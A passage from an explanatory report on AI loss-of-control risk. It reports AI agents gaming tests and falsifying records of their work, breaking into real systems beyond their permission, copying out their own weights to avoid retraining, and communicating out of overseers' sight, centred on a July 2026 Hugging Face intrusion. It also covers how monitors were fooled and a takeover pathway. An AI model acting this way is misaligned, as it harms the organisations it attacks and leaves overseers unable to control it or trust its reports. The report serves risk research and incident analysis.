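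Crime doesn't guarantee an income either, as the JADEPUFFER ransomware attack showed.

### Three levels of independence

An agent that earns enough to cover its costs may still be unable to replace itself after a shutdown, so earning alone does not make it self-sustaining. Even a self-sustaining population may depend on human industry for everything it uses. The table separates these two levels from Cotra's much higher one.

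| Level | What the AI must do for itself | What people still provide | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that pays its way | Earn more than it costs to run | Hardware, electricity, customers, and a replacement if somebody shuts it down | Profits in simulations, and in a shop with human help |
| A growing population | Obtain money or stolen machines, and make copies faster than people remove them | Chips, electricity, networks and customers | Separate tests of the parts, mostly under easy conditions |
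| A self-sufficient AI population | Run and expand every industry it depends on | Nothing | Cotra wrote in January that AI clearly lacked the necessary abilities |

The middle level is the one that matters for shutdown. People could in principle stop a population of agent copies at this level by cutting off its chips and electricity, but it would share data centres and power grids with everybody else. Turning those off would do enormous damage, so in practice people would have to find the copies one by one.

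### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

Cotra defines an AI population as self-sufficient if, were every human to die suddenly, the AI systems and the machines they control could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. In Asterisk, Cotra explains that the systems would need no mental or physical work from people.

To survive, AI agents would need robots to repair power stations, buildings and chips as they wore out. To grow, the agents could at first fit more copies on the same hardware by making their software more efficient. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods, they would also have to find new materials, cope with pollution from their factories and protect themselves against disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

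Cotra chose this milestone because it bears on the risk that AI kills everyone. AI systems that wiped out humanity before they were self-sufficient would soon stop working. The milestone is also easier to picture than "artificial general intelligence", and it exposes disagreements that vaguer terms hide. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population of AI systems might exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will within ten. Many people who believe general intelligence has already arrived would probably find that forecast absurd.

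The forecast depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI systems could run power plants but people still did the work, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the gap between ability and deployment to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers have strong reasons to automate and face little regulation. This is probably the most contestable part of the argument, because writing chip-design software is very different from building enough robots to run a mine. Cotra acknowledges the question needs more research.

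Self-sufficient AI systems could still be under human control, for example if companies deliberately built a fully automated supply chain and remained in charge of it. AI systems might also take power without being self-sufficient, while people still did essential physical work for them, for pay or under threat. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for this milestone before putting safeguards in place.

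### The Rogue Replication Timeline

A 2025 scenario, the *AI 2027* Rogue Replication Timeline, gave dates for the middle level. It is a blogger's alternative to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's story about the arrival of very powerful AI. In the blogger's version, the first AI that can copy itself across the cloud without human control appears in early 2026. About six months later, somebody openly releases a capable enough model, and the first wave of rogue agents follows.

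The scenario has about 100,000 copies running by November 2026. Some 70% of them focus on making money, 20% on cyberwarfare, 7% on miscellaneous goals and 3% on destruction. The total reaches about a million in early 2027. The copies count as "rogue" because nobody can control them any longer, even though many of the money-makers still send their profits to the people who released them.

Part of the first prediction has come true, since Palisade's tests in May 2026 showed the copying skill close to the date given in the scenario. But even Palisade's four-machine chain used prepared targets, and the model had no bills to pay, so the chain did not show that the model could survive on its own.

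There is much less evidence of the predicted wave. O'Reilly, an expert quoted that month in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, knew of nobody who had used self-copying language models in the wild. That was before the wave was due, so it doesn't show whether one came later. The best-documented attacks of the following months, JADEPUFFER and exploit_agent, were not examples of self-copying models either.

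A small number of rogue agents could exist unreported, but a hundred thousand would be much harder to miss. Even at $1–2 an hour each, their hardware would cost roughly $0.9–1.8 billion a year to rent, and most of that money would have to come from customers or victims. The scenario's figure for November therefore looks far too high.

Its author did not expect the first wave to be a catastrophe. A companion post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, calls the rogue AIs of mid-2026 "too dumb" to matter much. In the comments on the *AI 2027* Rogue Replication Timeline, the author argues that the more capable models of 2027 would be too large for the rogue population to exceed a few million. The scenario's most dangerous escape comes in October 2027, when a leading company's own system breaks out after learning that the company plans to replace it. An escape like that would begin with a rogue deployment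 inside the company, so the system would not need to earn money for its first server.

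## Possible in a laboratory and happening in the world

An AI system that escaped inside its own company would not have to pay for its first server, but it would still need more than ability. Four conditions lie between a laboratory success and the same event in the world:

- Somebody tells an agent to do it, or the agent tries unasked.
- The agent has access to the networks, tools and accounts it needs.
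- It gets past defences that nobody has weakened for a test.
- Nobody stops it before it finishes.

The researchers handled almost all of this in Palisade's self-copying tests, so Air and colleagues present their results only as a measure of capability.

Access is easy to overlook because testers usually provide it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, divide it into affordances, which are the resources and opportunities open to a system, and permissions, which are what it has authority to do with them. A system can have either without the other, and in some of Anthropic's evaluations Claude models had internet access without permission to use it. After the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the open internet and broken into the systems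 of three real organisations. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies concentrate on what agents can access, because nobody yet understands agents' capabilities and propensities well enough to rely on them. For example, a company can decide whether an agent needs an internet connection even if it can't be sure what the agent will try.

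### Why test results mislead in both directions

A model's success in the laboratory may depend on easy conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its RepliBench tests of self-replication skills from simplified versions of real tasks, and it warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in reality or would try to. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. Averaging the scores for these tasks makes a model look closer to replicating than it is, because a real attempt requires every step to succeed.

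METR found that agents had cheated in some of their apparently successful runs on long tasks, for instance by hacking the evaluation.

A model's failure on a test can mislead too, because it may reflect the testers' lack of effort. AISI spent two weeks improving a hacking agent's harness and instructions, and the agent's results improved without any change to the model. On a standard software benchmark in late 2024, the best harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal one. Criminals who spend months on a model may get more out of it than evaluators who had two weeks before its release.

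A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when told to, and AISI confirmed that they can do it subtly. AISI also ran an automated search through more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests to find out whether models do it unasked. No model had written in its reasoning that it intended to underperform, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

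That result is reassuring about the models of 2025, but the search could only find sandbagging that a model had put into words. Detection is also least reliable on difficult tasks, where models make more honest mistakes and monitors struggle to tell those from deliberate ones. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity worked well on small models at every level of difficulty, but their accuracy fell when AISI tried them on a larger model doing a complex task with tools, which is the kind of task most dangerous capabilities involve.

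### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a perfect test of capability leaves open how often anything will happen. The expected number of events is

runs × attempt rate × success rate

where the attempt rate is the share of runs in which the agent tries, and the success rate is the share of those attempts that work. Suppose people run an agent ten million times, it attempts a break-in once in every million runs, and 10% of its attempts succeed. The expected number of break-ins is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 1.

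The table keeps the same two rates and changes only the number of runs. The last column assumes that runs are independent.

| Runs | Expected attempts | Expected break-ins | Chance of at least one break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | 10 | Above 99.9% |

The first row is about the size of a typical safety test. The testers would have a one in a thousand chance of seeing even a failed break-in attempt, so they would almost certainly report, accurately, that they saw none. With enough use, break-ins would still happen, even though attempts are too rare for any test to find. Wider use can also cancel out safety improvements. If a developer makes its model ten times less likely to attempt a break-in and customers then use it ten times as much, the expected number of attempts stays the same.

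Real runs aren't independent, because copies of one model may all meet the same trigger on the same day. This doesn't change the expected number of incidents, but it makes them cluster, so twenty could happen in one week after years with none.

One way round the problem is to measure how close a model comes to misbehaving on each test question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model answers n queries once each, the chance of at least one bad answer is

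1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest values of p, and a small test probably won't include the worst of them, so the method extrapolates. It converts each p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it, which lets them estimate the worst query in 100,000 from a test of 1,000.

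The method works fairly well. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a wide margin for planning, since a forecast of one incident would be consistent with ten. The method also assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. This is reasonable for people asking how to make a dangerous chemical, which the misuse forecasts covered, but doubtful for an agent that spends days in situations nobody thought to test.

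Anthropic's review gives a rare example of an actual count. It found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, ten million runs would include roughly 425 affected ones. But the rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, because the runs were evaluations, some of them hacking exercises. It also combines how often the connection was open with how often Claude used it. If only a few runs had a live connection, the rate among those runs was far higher.

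### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published the Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of these conditions inside AI companies that February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, including how their staff used agents. METR examined what the agents could do, what they tried to do, and whether their attempts would get past safeguards. The law firm Akerman sums up these three questions as means, motive and opportunity.

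To assess agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and evidence from the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a hidden operation needs.

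The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent could still have a motive for a rogue deployment, since unauthorised copies of itself might help it complete a task.

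To test opportunity, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered their notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because they have to reason in writing to solve hard problems and monitors can read that writing. This protection would weaken if a future model could plan an escape without writing out its reasoning.

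METR found that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also found that they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The upper limit is the more informative half of the finding, because few assessments rule anything out. But it depends on somebody investigating, and a company investigates only when it has a reason to. It is also out of date, because METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and the companies have since built much stronger models. The lower half is only a judgement about what could have happened.

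### Attempts that nobody asked for

For several years, the best evidence on whether models would try to replicate unprompted was that no one had seen them do it. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated more broadly that no model in the institute's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour".

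Other researchers had already seen models copy themselves without being told to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of 21 models showed a pronounced tendency towards "uncontrolled" self-replication under pressure. They placed each agent on a cluster, a group of computers that run many copies of a service, and gave it tools to manage them. The agent had to relieve an overloaded service in one setting, and keep a service available while an outside process kept removing copies in the other. The prompts did not mention replication. Each model had ten trials in each setting, and the researchers counted a trial as overuse if the agent made more copies than the task required.

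| Model | Overuse when the service was overloaded | Overuse when copies were being removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |

These results are compatible with AISI's because the conditions were different. Adding copies is the normal way to relieve an overloaded service, so the agents had an obvious and legitimate reason to replicate, and they had the access to do it. "Uncontrolled" meant only that they made too many copies. The closed models ran on their developers' computers throughout, so their "copies" were extra instances of a service and did not include the models' weights.

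Zhang and colleagues conclude that a threat to an agent's survival can unlock risky behaviour. The table supports this for the two Claude models and GPT-4o, but o4-mini and Qwen2.5-72B overused less under threat. In a further test, the researchers forbade agents to use the cluster's resources, then added a warning that failure would mean shutdown. With the warning, o4-mini replicated in 30% of trials instead of 20%, a difference of one trial in ten. More worryingly, Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial despite the ban.

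Stronger pressure has led a model to try to take its own weights. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The researchers designed the situation to provoke this, so those percentages can't be used as the attempt rate in the formula above, but they show that the rate depends heavily on circumstances. METR largely discounted such demonstrations when it assessed motive.

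Then, in July 2026, agents in one of AISI's own tests attacked real people and organisations without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

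AISI had arranged much of the access. It had given the agents an open internet connection so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The exercise was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

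The four conditions at the start of this section explain why, as far as AISI could establish, no harm followed. The agents had access and made the attempt, but the defences held. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI's security team then noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour, three days after the behaviour began on 25 July. AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases, because avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant and not on a technical barrier.

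None of the four most serious behaviours that AISI describes was self-replication, so its December 2025 finding still stands on that narrow point, but the government's broader statement no longer describes AISI's tests. By then, ordinary use had also caused unexpected damage. Bollinger and colleagues describe how, in December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was asked to fix a routine bug, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. The agent had enough access to do this during ordinary work, without being threatened or having its filters switched off for a test.

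### Indicators, indications and detection

People who watch for such events need to separate behaviour that would be worrying from behaviour that has occurred. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a distinction from intelligence agencies to do this. An indicator is a behaviour that would signal a loss of control, such as deception, resistance to shutdown or unauthorised acquisition of resources. An indication is documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring. For example, an agent inventing people to deceive a maintainer is an indicator, and AISI's logs from July are an indication of it.

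The institute, an American think tank, lists seven indicators and grades the evidence from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (control has broken down). At Level 1, indications come only from research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across deployments. These levels nearly separate laboratory findings from real-world events, but several research findings that point to the same indicator also count as Level 2, so a Level 2 rating alone doesn't show whether anything has happened outside a laboratory.

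In August the Institute for Security and Technology rated the summer's incidents, including those at Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI, as Level 2. That rating is defensible, since there were only a handful of cases and none caused serious harm. But the criteria for Level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case and evidence of strategic concealment, and AISI's worst case arguably met both. The right level therefore depends on whether a case must meet all of a level's criteria or only some.

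Companies and testers hold most of the evidence. *Signals in the Noise*, the June 2026 paper by Bollinger and colleagues, examines what outsiders could detect from public information. It draws on 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI to identify 12 traces, and rates each for feasibility and value. Transcripts of odd behaviour that users post online score high on both, and one observatory has already collected hundreds of incidents this way. Detecting replication across computer networks would be very valuable, but outsiders have little chance of doing so unless a regulator gives them access to private data.

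The paper's most promising technical method is to watch traffic to the few large companies that run leading models, since an agent that uses such a model must contact one of them for every step of its reasoning. This should work for those agents, but it would miss an agent like Palisade's Qwen models, which run from their own copies of the weights and don't contact a provider. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders see less as agents move onto local machines, and conclude that open sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

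The paper also finds that as agents prove useful, the people in charge of them check their work less carefully and lose track of what the agents have done, so insiders may miss things too. Detection would then get worse exactly where agents have the most access.

### What silence proves

The absence of reports is stronger evidence that something has not happened if it would probably have been reported. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a rogue population of agents exists. If the world would have had a 90% chance of hearing about such a population, the absence of reports should lower that estimate to about 9%. If the chance of hearing about it was only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

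The absence of reported incidents is therefore much better evidence against a large population of rogue agents than against three of them on a company's own servers. Events in 2026 show how weak that evidence can be. When Bollinger and colleagues published their paper on 23 June, they wrote that nobody had confirmed a real-world incident of the kind their methods were meant to find. The earliest of Anthropic's six runs had already taken place in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, when another company's incident gave it a reason to look.

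A search that finds no cases still puts an upper limit on how often they occur. If n independent runs contain no cases, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. The monitor found no sandbagging in AISI's 2,700 transcripts, which gives a limit of about one in 900. Even if the monitor had missed no cases, a rate just under that limit would produce about 11,000 cases in ten million runs.

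Better records would tighten such limits. Ten million logged runs without an attempt would put the attempt rate below about one in 3.3 million, provided the monitoring would have caught an attempt and the runs resembled the ones people worry about. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

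## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 measured against the definitions

The Hugging Face intrusion is unusually well documented. Hugging Face logged what happened on its systems, OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and outside researchers analysed about 1,300 of those transcripts.

### What happened

In early July, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The other, which did most of what followed, was a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never planned to release. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had switched off some safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, so the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, without open access to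 the internet.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% came from those 198. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them turned a shared internal service into a message board, and agents got past the controls on internet access.

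On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's live systems. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single program to administrator-level access to several groups of servers. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

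In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and nobody knows how far it would otherwise have gone.

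Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events and an attack driven "end to end" by AI agents, but the company did not know which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found that they held some of the login details that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

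### What the agents were after

OpenAI's accounts of the agents' aim differ. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. The technical report of 26 August also describes agents trying to find or steal solutions. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a blog post from the same day, says that most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating and were thinking about how the test would be graded.

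Wijk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated grader would check how they got each answer and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how that grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

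The later account is better supported because it draws on most of the agents' messages and transcripts, whereas OpenAI made its first statement a day after connecting its agents to the attack. Some agents may nonetheless have been looking for solutions. An agent's motive helps predict when it will stop, since one that is looking for an answer can stop once it finds it, but an agent trying to satisfy an imaginary examiner may never be sure it has done enough. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer.

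### Who chose the target, and who gave the orders

OpenAI's staff started the agents and told them to attack particular test programs, each through a specified flaw, but nobody mentioned Hugging Face. The main definition of autonomous intrusion given earlier allows a person to choose the victim, so the case goes further than that definition requires. It also meets the first condition of the harder variant, that the agent turns to a break-in while doing another task. That task was also hacking, however, so the case is weaker evidence about what an agent would do during an ordinary task such as booking a flight.

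The agents carried out the attack without human direction, but they did direct one another. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face because doing so was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken such messages for instructions, and one researcher told them that the agents' training in teamwork could explain this. The attack still counts as unaided under a definition that rules out human help, but it would be harder to classify under one that required every agent to act on its own initiative.

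People made the attack easier by switching off filters, setting impossible tasks and giving the agents a shared service they could misuse. None of this amounts to suggesting or approving a step in the break-in.

### Whether the target was live and defended

Hugging Face's systems were live and defended, though it is hard to say how well, and the company had not agreed to a test. The agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about, so the intrusion was not simply the result of a missed update. Hugging Face's detection system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, caught the intrusion. But the agents spread through its servers over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the earlier response was slower.

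The agents also got past more than one protection, because they had to gain further access after their first commands ran. The case therefore counts as an unaided break-in to a defended live system. It ranks above JADEPUFFER and exploit_agent, which attacked flaws that the owners could have fixed.

### Success, time, cost and evidence

The main definition requires only one success within 30 days, and the agents succeeded within days. Their success rate is harder to state because it depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The runs were also not independent, since one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

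The intrusion might have cost more than a human team would charge, which is the definition's limit. OpenAI has not published the agents' budgets, but some could run for days, and the agents that drove the attack used very large amounts of computing. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing just to analyse the records.

The evidence is strong but doesn't quite meet the definition, which requires an independent investigator to confirm everything from both sets of logs. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour but relied on the two companies for some technical details of the break-in. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped validate OpenAI's findings, was working on OpenAI's side. Still, the victim's and the developer's evidence matched, which would be hard to explain if either had the basic story wrong.

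Hugging Face's logs showed that agents were carrying out the attack, but not whether someone, such as a criminal, had told them to target Hugging Face. Only OpenAI's transcripts showed that nobody had given that order.

### Whether a test can happen "in the wild"

An intrusion is "in the wild" if it occurs on systems whose owners did not agree to it. The Hugging Face intrusion meets this definition, even though it began as a test. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace login details, just as it would have after a criminal attack.

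OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness its ordinary customers use. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can break into a defended company, but it gives no estimate of how often customers' agents would try.

| Definition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous intrusion, easier variant | Yes | It sets no cost limit and accepts the agent's own logs |
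| Autonomous intrusion, main definition | Probably | The cost is unknown, and no single investigator confirmed every part |
| Autonomous intrusion, harder variant | No | It requires break-ins at three defended organisations |
| Highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) | No | The attack lasted days, and OpenAI supplied the computing power |
| Self-replication | No | OpenAI, not the agents, started each new agent |
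| Self-sustaining agent | No | The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and did not pay for them |

The intrusion does not meet the harder variant because Hugging Face is the only organisation the agents clearly broke into. The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and used a few accounts on other services. But the Modal application did not require a login, and using an exposed password for one account is not the same as breaking into the organisation that hosts it.

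### Why the agents were not self-sustaining

The agents controlled machines at Hugging Face, but the models making the decisions ran at OpenAI. When a large group of agents stopped on 12 July, the others did not replace them. OpenAI could end the activity by stopping its own test runs, and it later locked away the research model's weights.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. They then gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Although the earlier agents could not copy themselves, they had in effect passed on what they had learned to agents that OpenAI was starting anyway.

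Control of a research cluster is also much closer to what a rogue deployment would need. OpenAI knew these agents were running but, for most of the period, did not know what they were doing. A company that counts only agents it did not start would miss cases like this.

### The signals OpenAI missed

Agents had used a message board before the one of 8 July. In May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and agents were soon exchanging messages regularly. By the end of the month, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.

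On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to the shared service. It rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents had a new board the next day.

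The people who saw these signs did not connect them. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or its importance. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes the company's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which OpenAI changed to "should have" in the blog post.

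OpenAI's agents had also been posting on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, since 24 May, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. A human moderator began deleting the posts on 2 June, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and created backup pages when they noticed the deletions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, in which agents shared test answers and ways around their restrictions. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* gives more than 15,000 edits, which may reflect a different way of counting.

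The wiki episode was a sign of propensity, because the agents were communicating where nobody had authorised them to. It was not a break-in, since posting on an open wiki requires no intrusion. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had published the story. OpenAI said the episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach. According to SiliconANGLE, it also told the public that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, as a research question rather than a security one. This matters for tracking milestones because companies report security incidents to the people affected but may leave research findings for a later paper.

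### Similar cases at other developers

The break-ins at three organisations that Anthropic found in its own tests involved three different models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how each behaved when it met evidence that its targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the systems were real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
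- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

These cases meet fewer of the conditions than the Hugging Face intrusion does. Anthropic had told the models to break into something, a mistake had left the internet connection open, and the models mostly used basic techniques against weak defences. They are still worrying in one respect, because the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach before publishing its findings had not noticed the intrusions, whereas Hugging Face had noticed its own.

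In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but by 31 August its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both poor operational security and two faults in the models: they reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Meta became the third major developer to disclose such a case (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Meta said that its model exploited a flaw in an outside service after Irregular, a testing company, accidentally gave the model internet access (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular, which had also run the tests in Anthropic's cases, said that the cause was the same and that the model had not escaped from a secure environment.

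Google also had three cases. Willison (2026) notes that Google knew about them in July but disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google said its model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Under an event milestone, that explanation does not justify the silence, because the model had already entered the systems.

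### How close this was to a takeover

The most alarming conclusion came from Cotra, who wrote in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In this incident, over a thousand agents worked together for days on ambitious plans to deceive a grader, whereas the earlier cases typically involved one agent altering a test so that it would pass.

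Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to try hard to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. She expects agents to be capable of this within about six months, or by roughly the end of February 2027. Some readers took this as a forecast of a takeover within six months, so Cotra explained that the hidden agents would first weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. They would gain influence as the company handed more work to AI, and could seize power once governments and armies depended on the same systems.

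The "50%" is an impression rather than a measurement, and the second half of the distance could be much harder than the first. The July events also give some evidence against the later steps. Once OpenAI investigated the 19 July alert, it removed the agents' accounts and began stopping the tests within about a day. This fits METR's finding in May that agents could not sustain a large rogue deployment against a determined effort to shut it down. But OpenAI took 11 days to start shutting them down, and Cotra's scenario depends on agents that disable the alarm.

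Another objection is that "rogue" is the wrong word because the agents were simply trying too hard to pass a test. The transcripts offer good support for this. About 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done, but wherever the agents explained their reasons, they were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. The objection fits less well with the behaviour of some agents that knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, sometimes under pressure from other agents. And a human investigator would have to read the same falsified records, whatever the agents had intended.

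OpenAI calls the incident both a "warning shot" and an "outlier scenario" resulting from a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own findings weaken the case for calling it an outlier. OpenAI found that probing of off-limits systems and serious unauthorised communication had both become more common while it was training the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems, while the same model without the extra training did not misbehave to the same degree. The July combination may have been rare, but developers know that flawed exercises get into training, and Anthropic had flagged problems in over 10% of its own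 exercises that spring.

### What the investigators could not see

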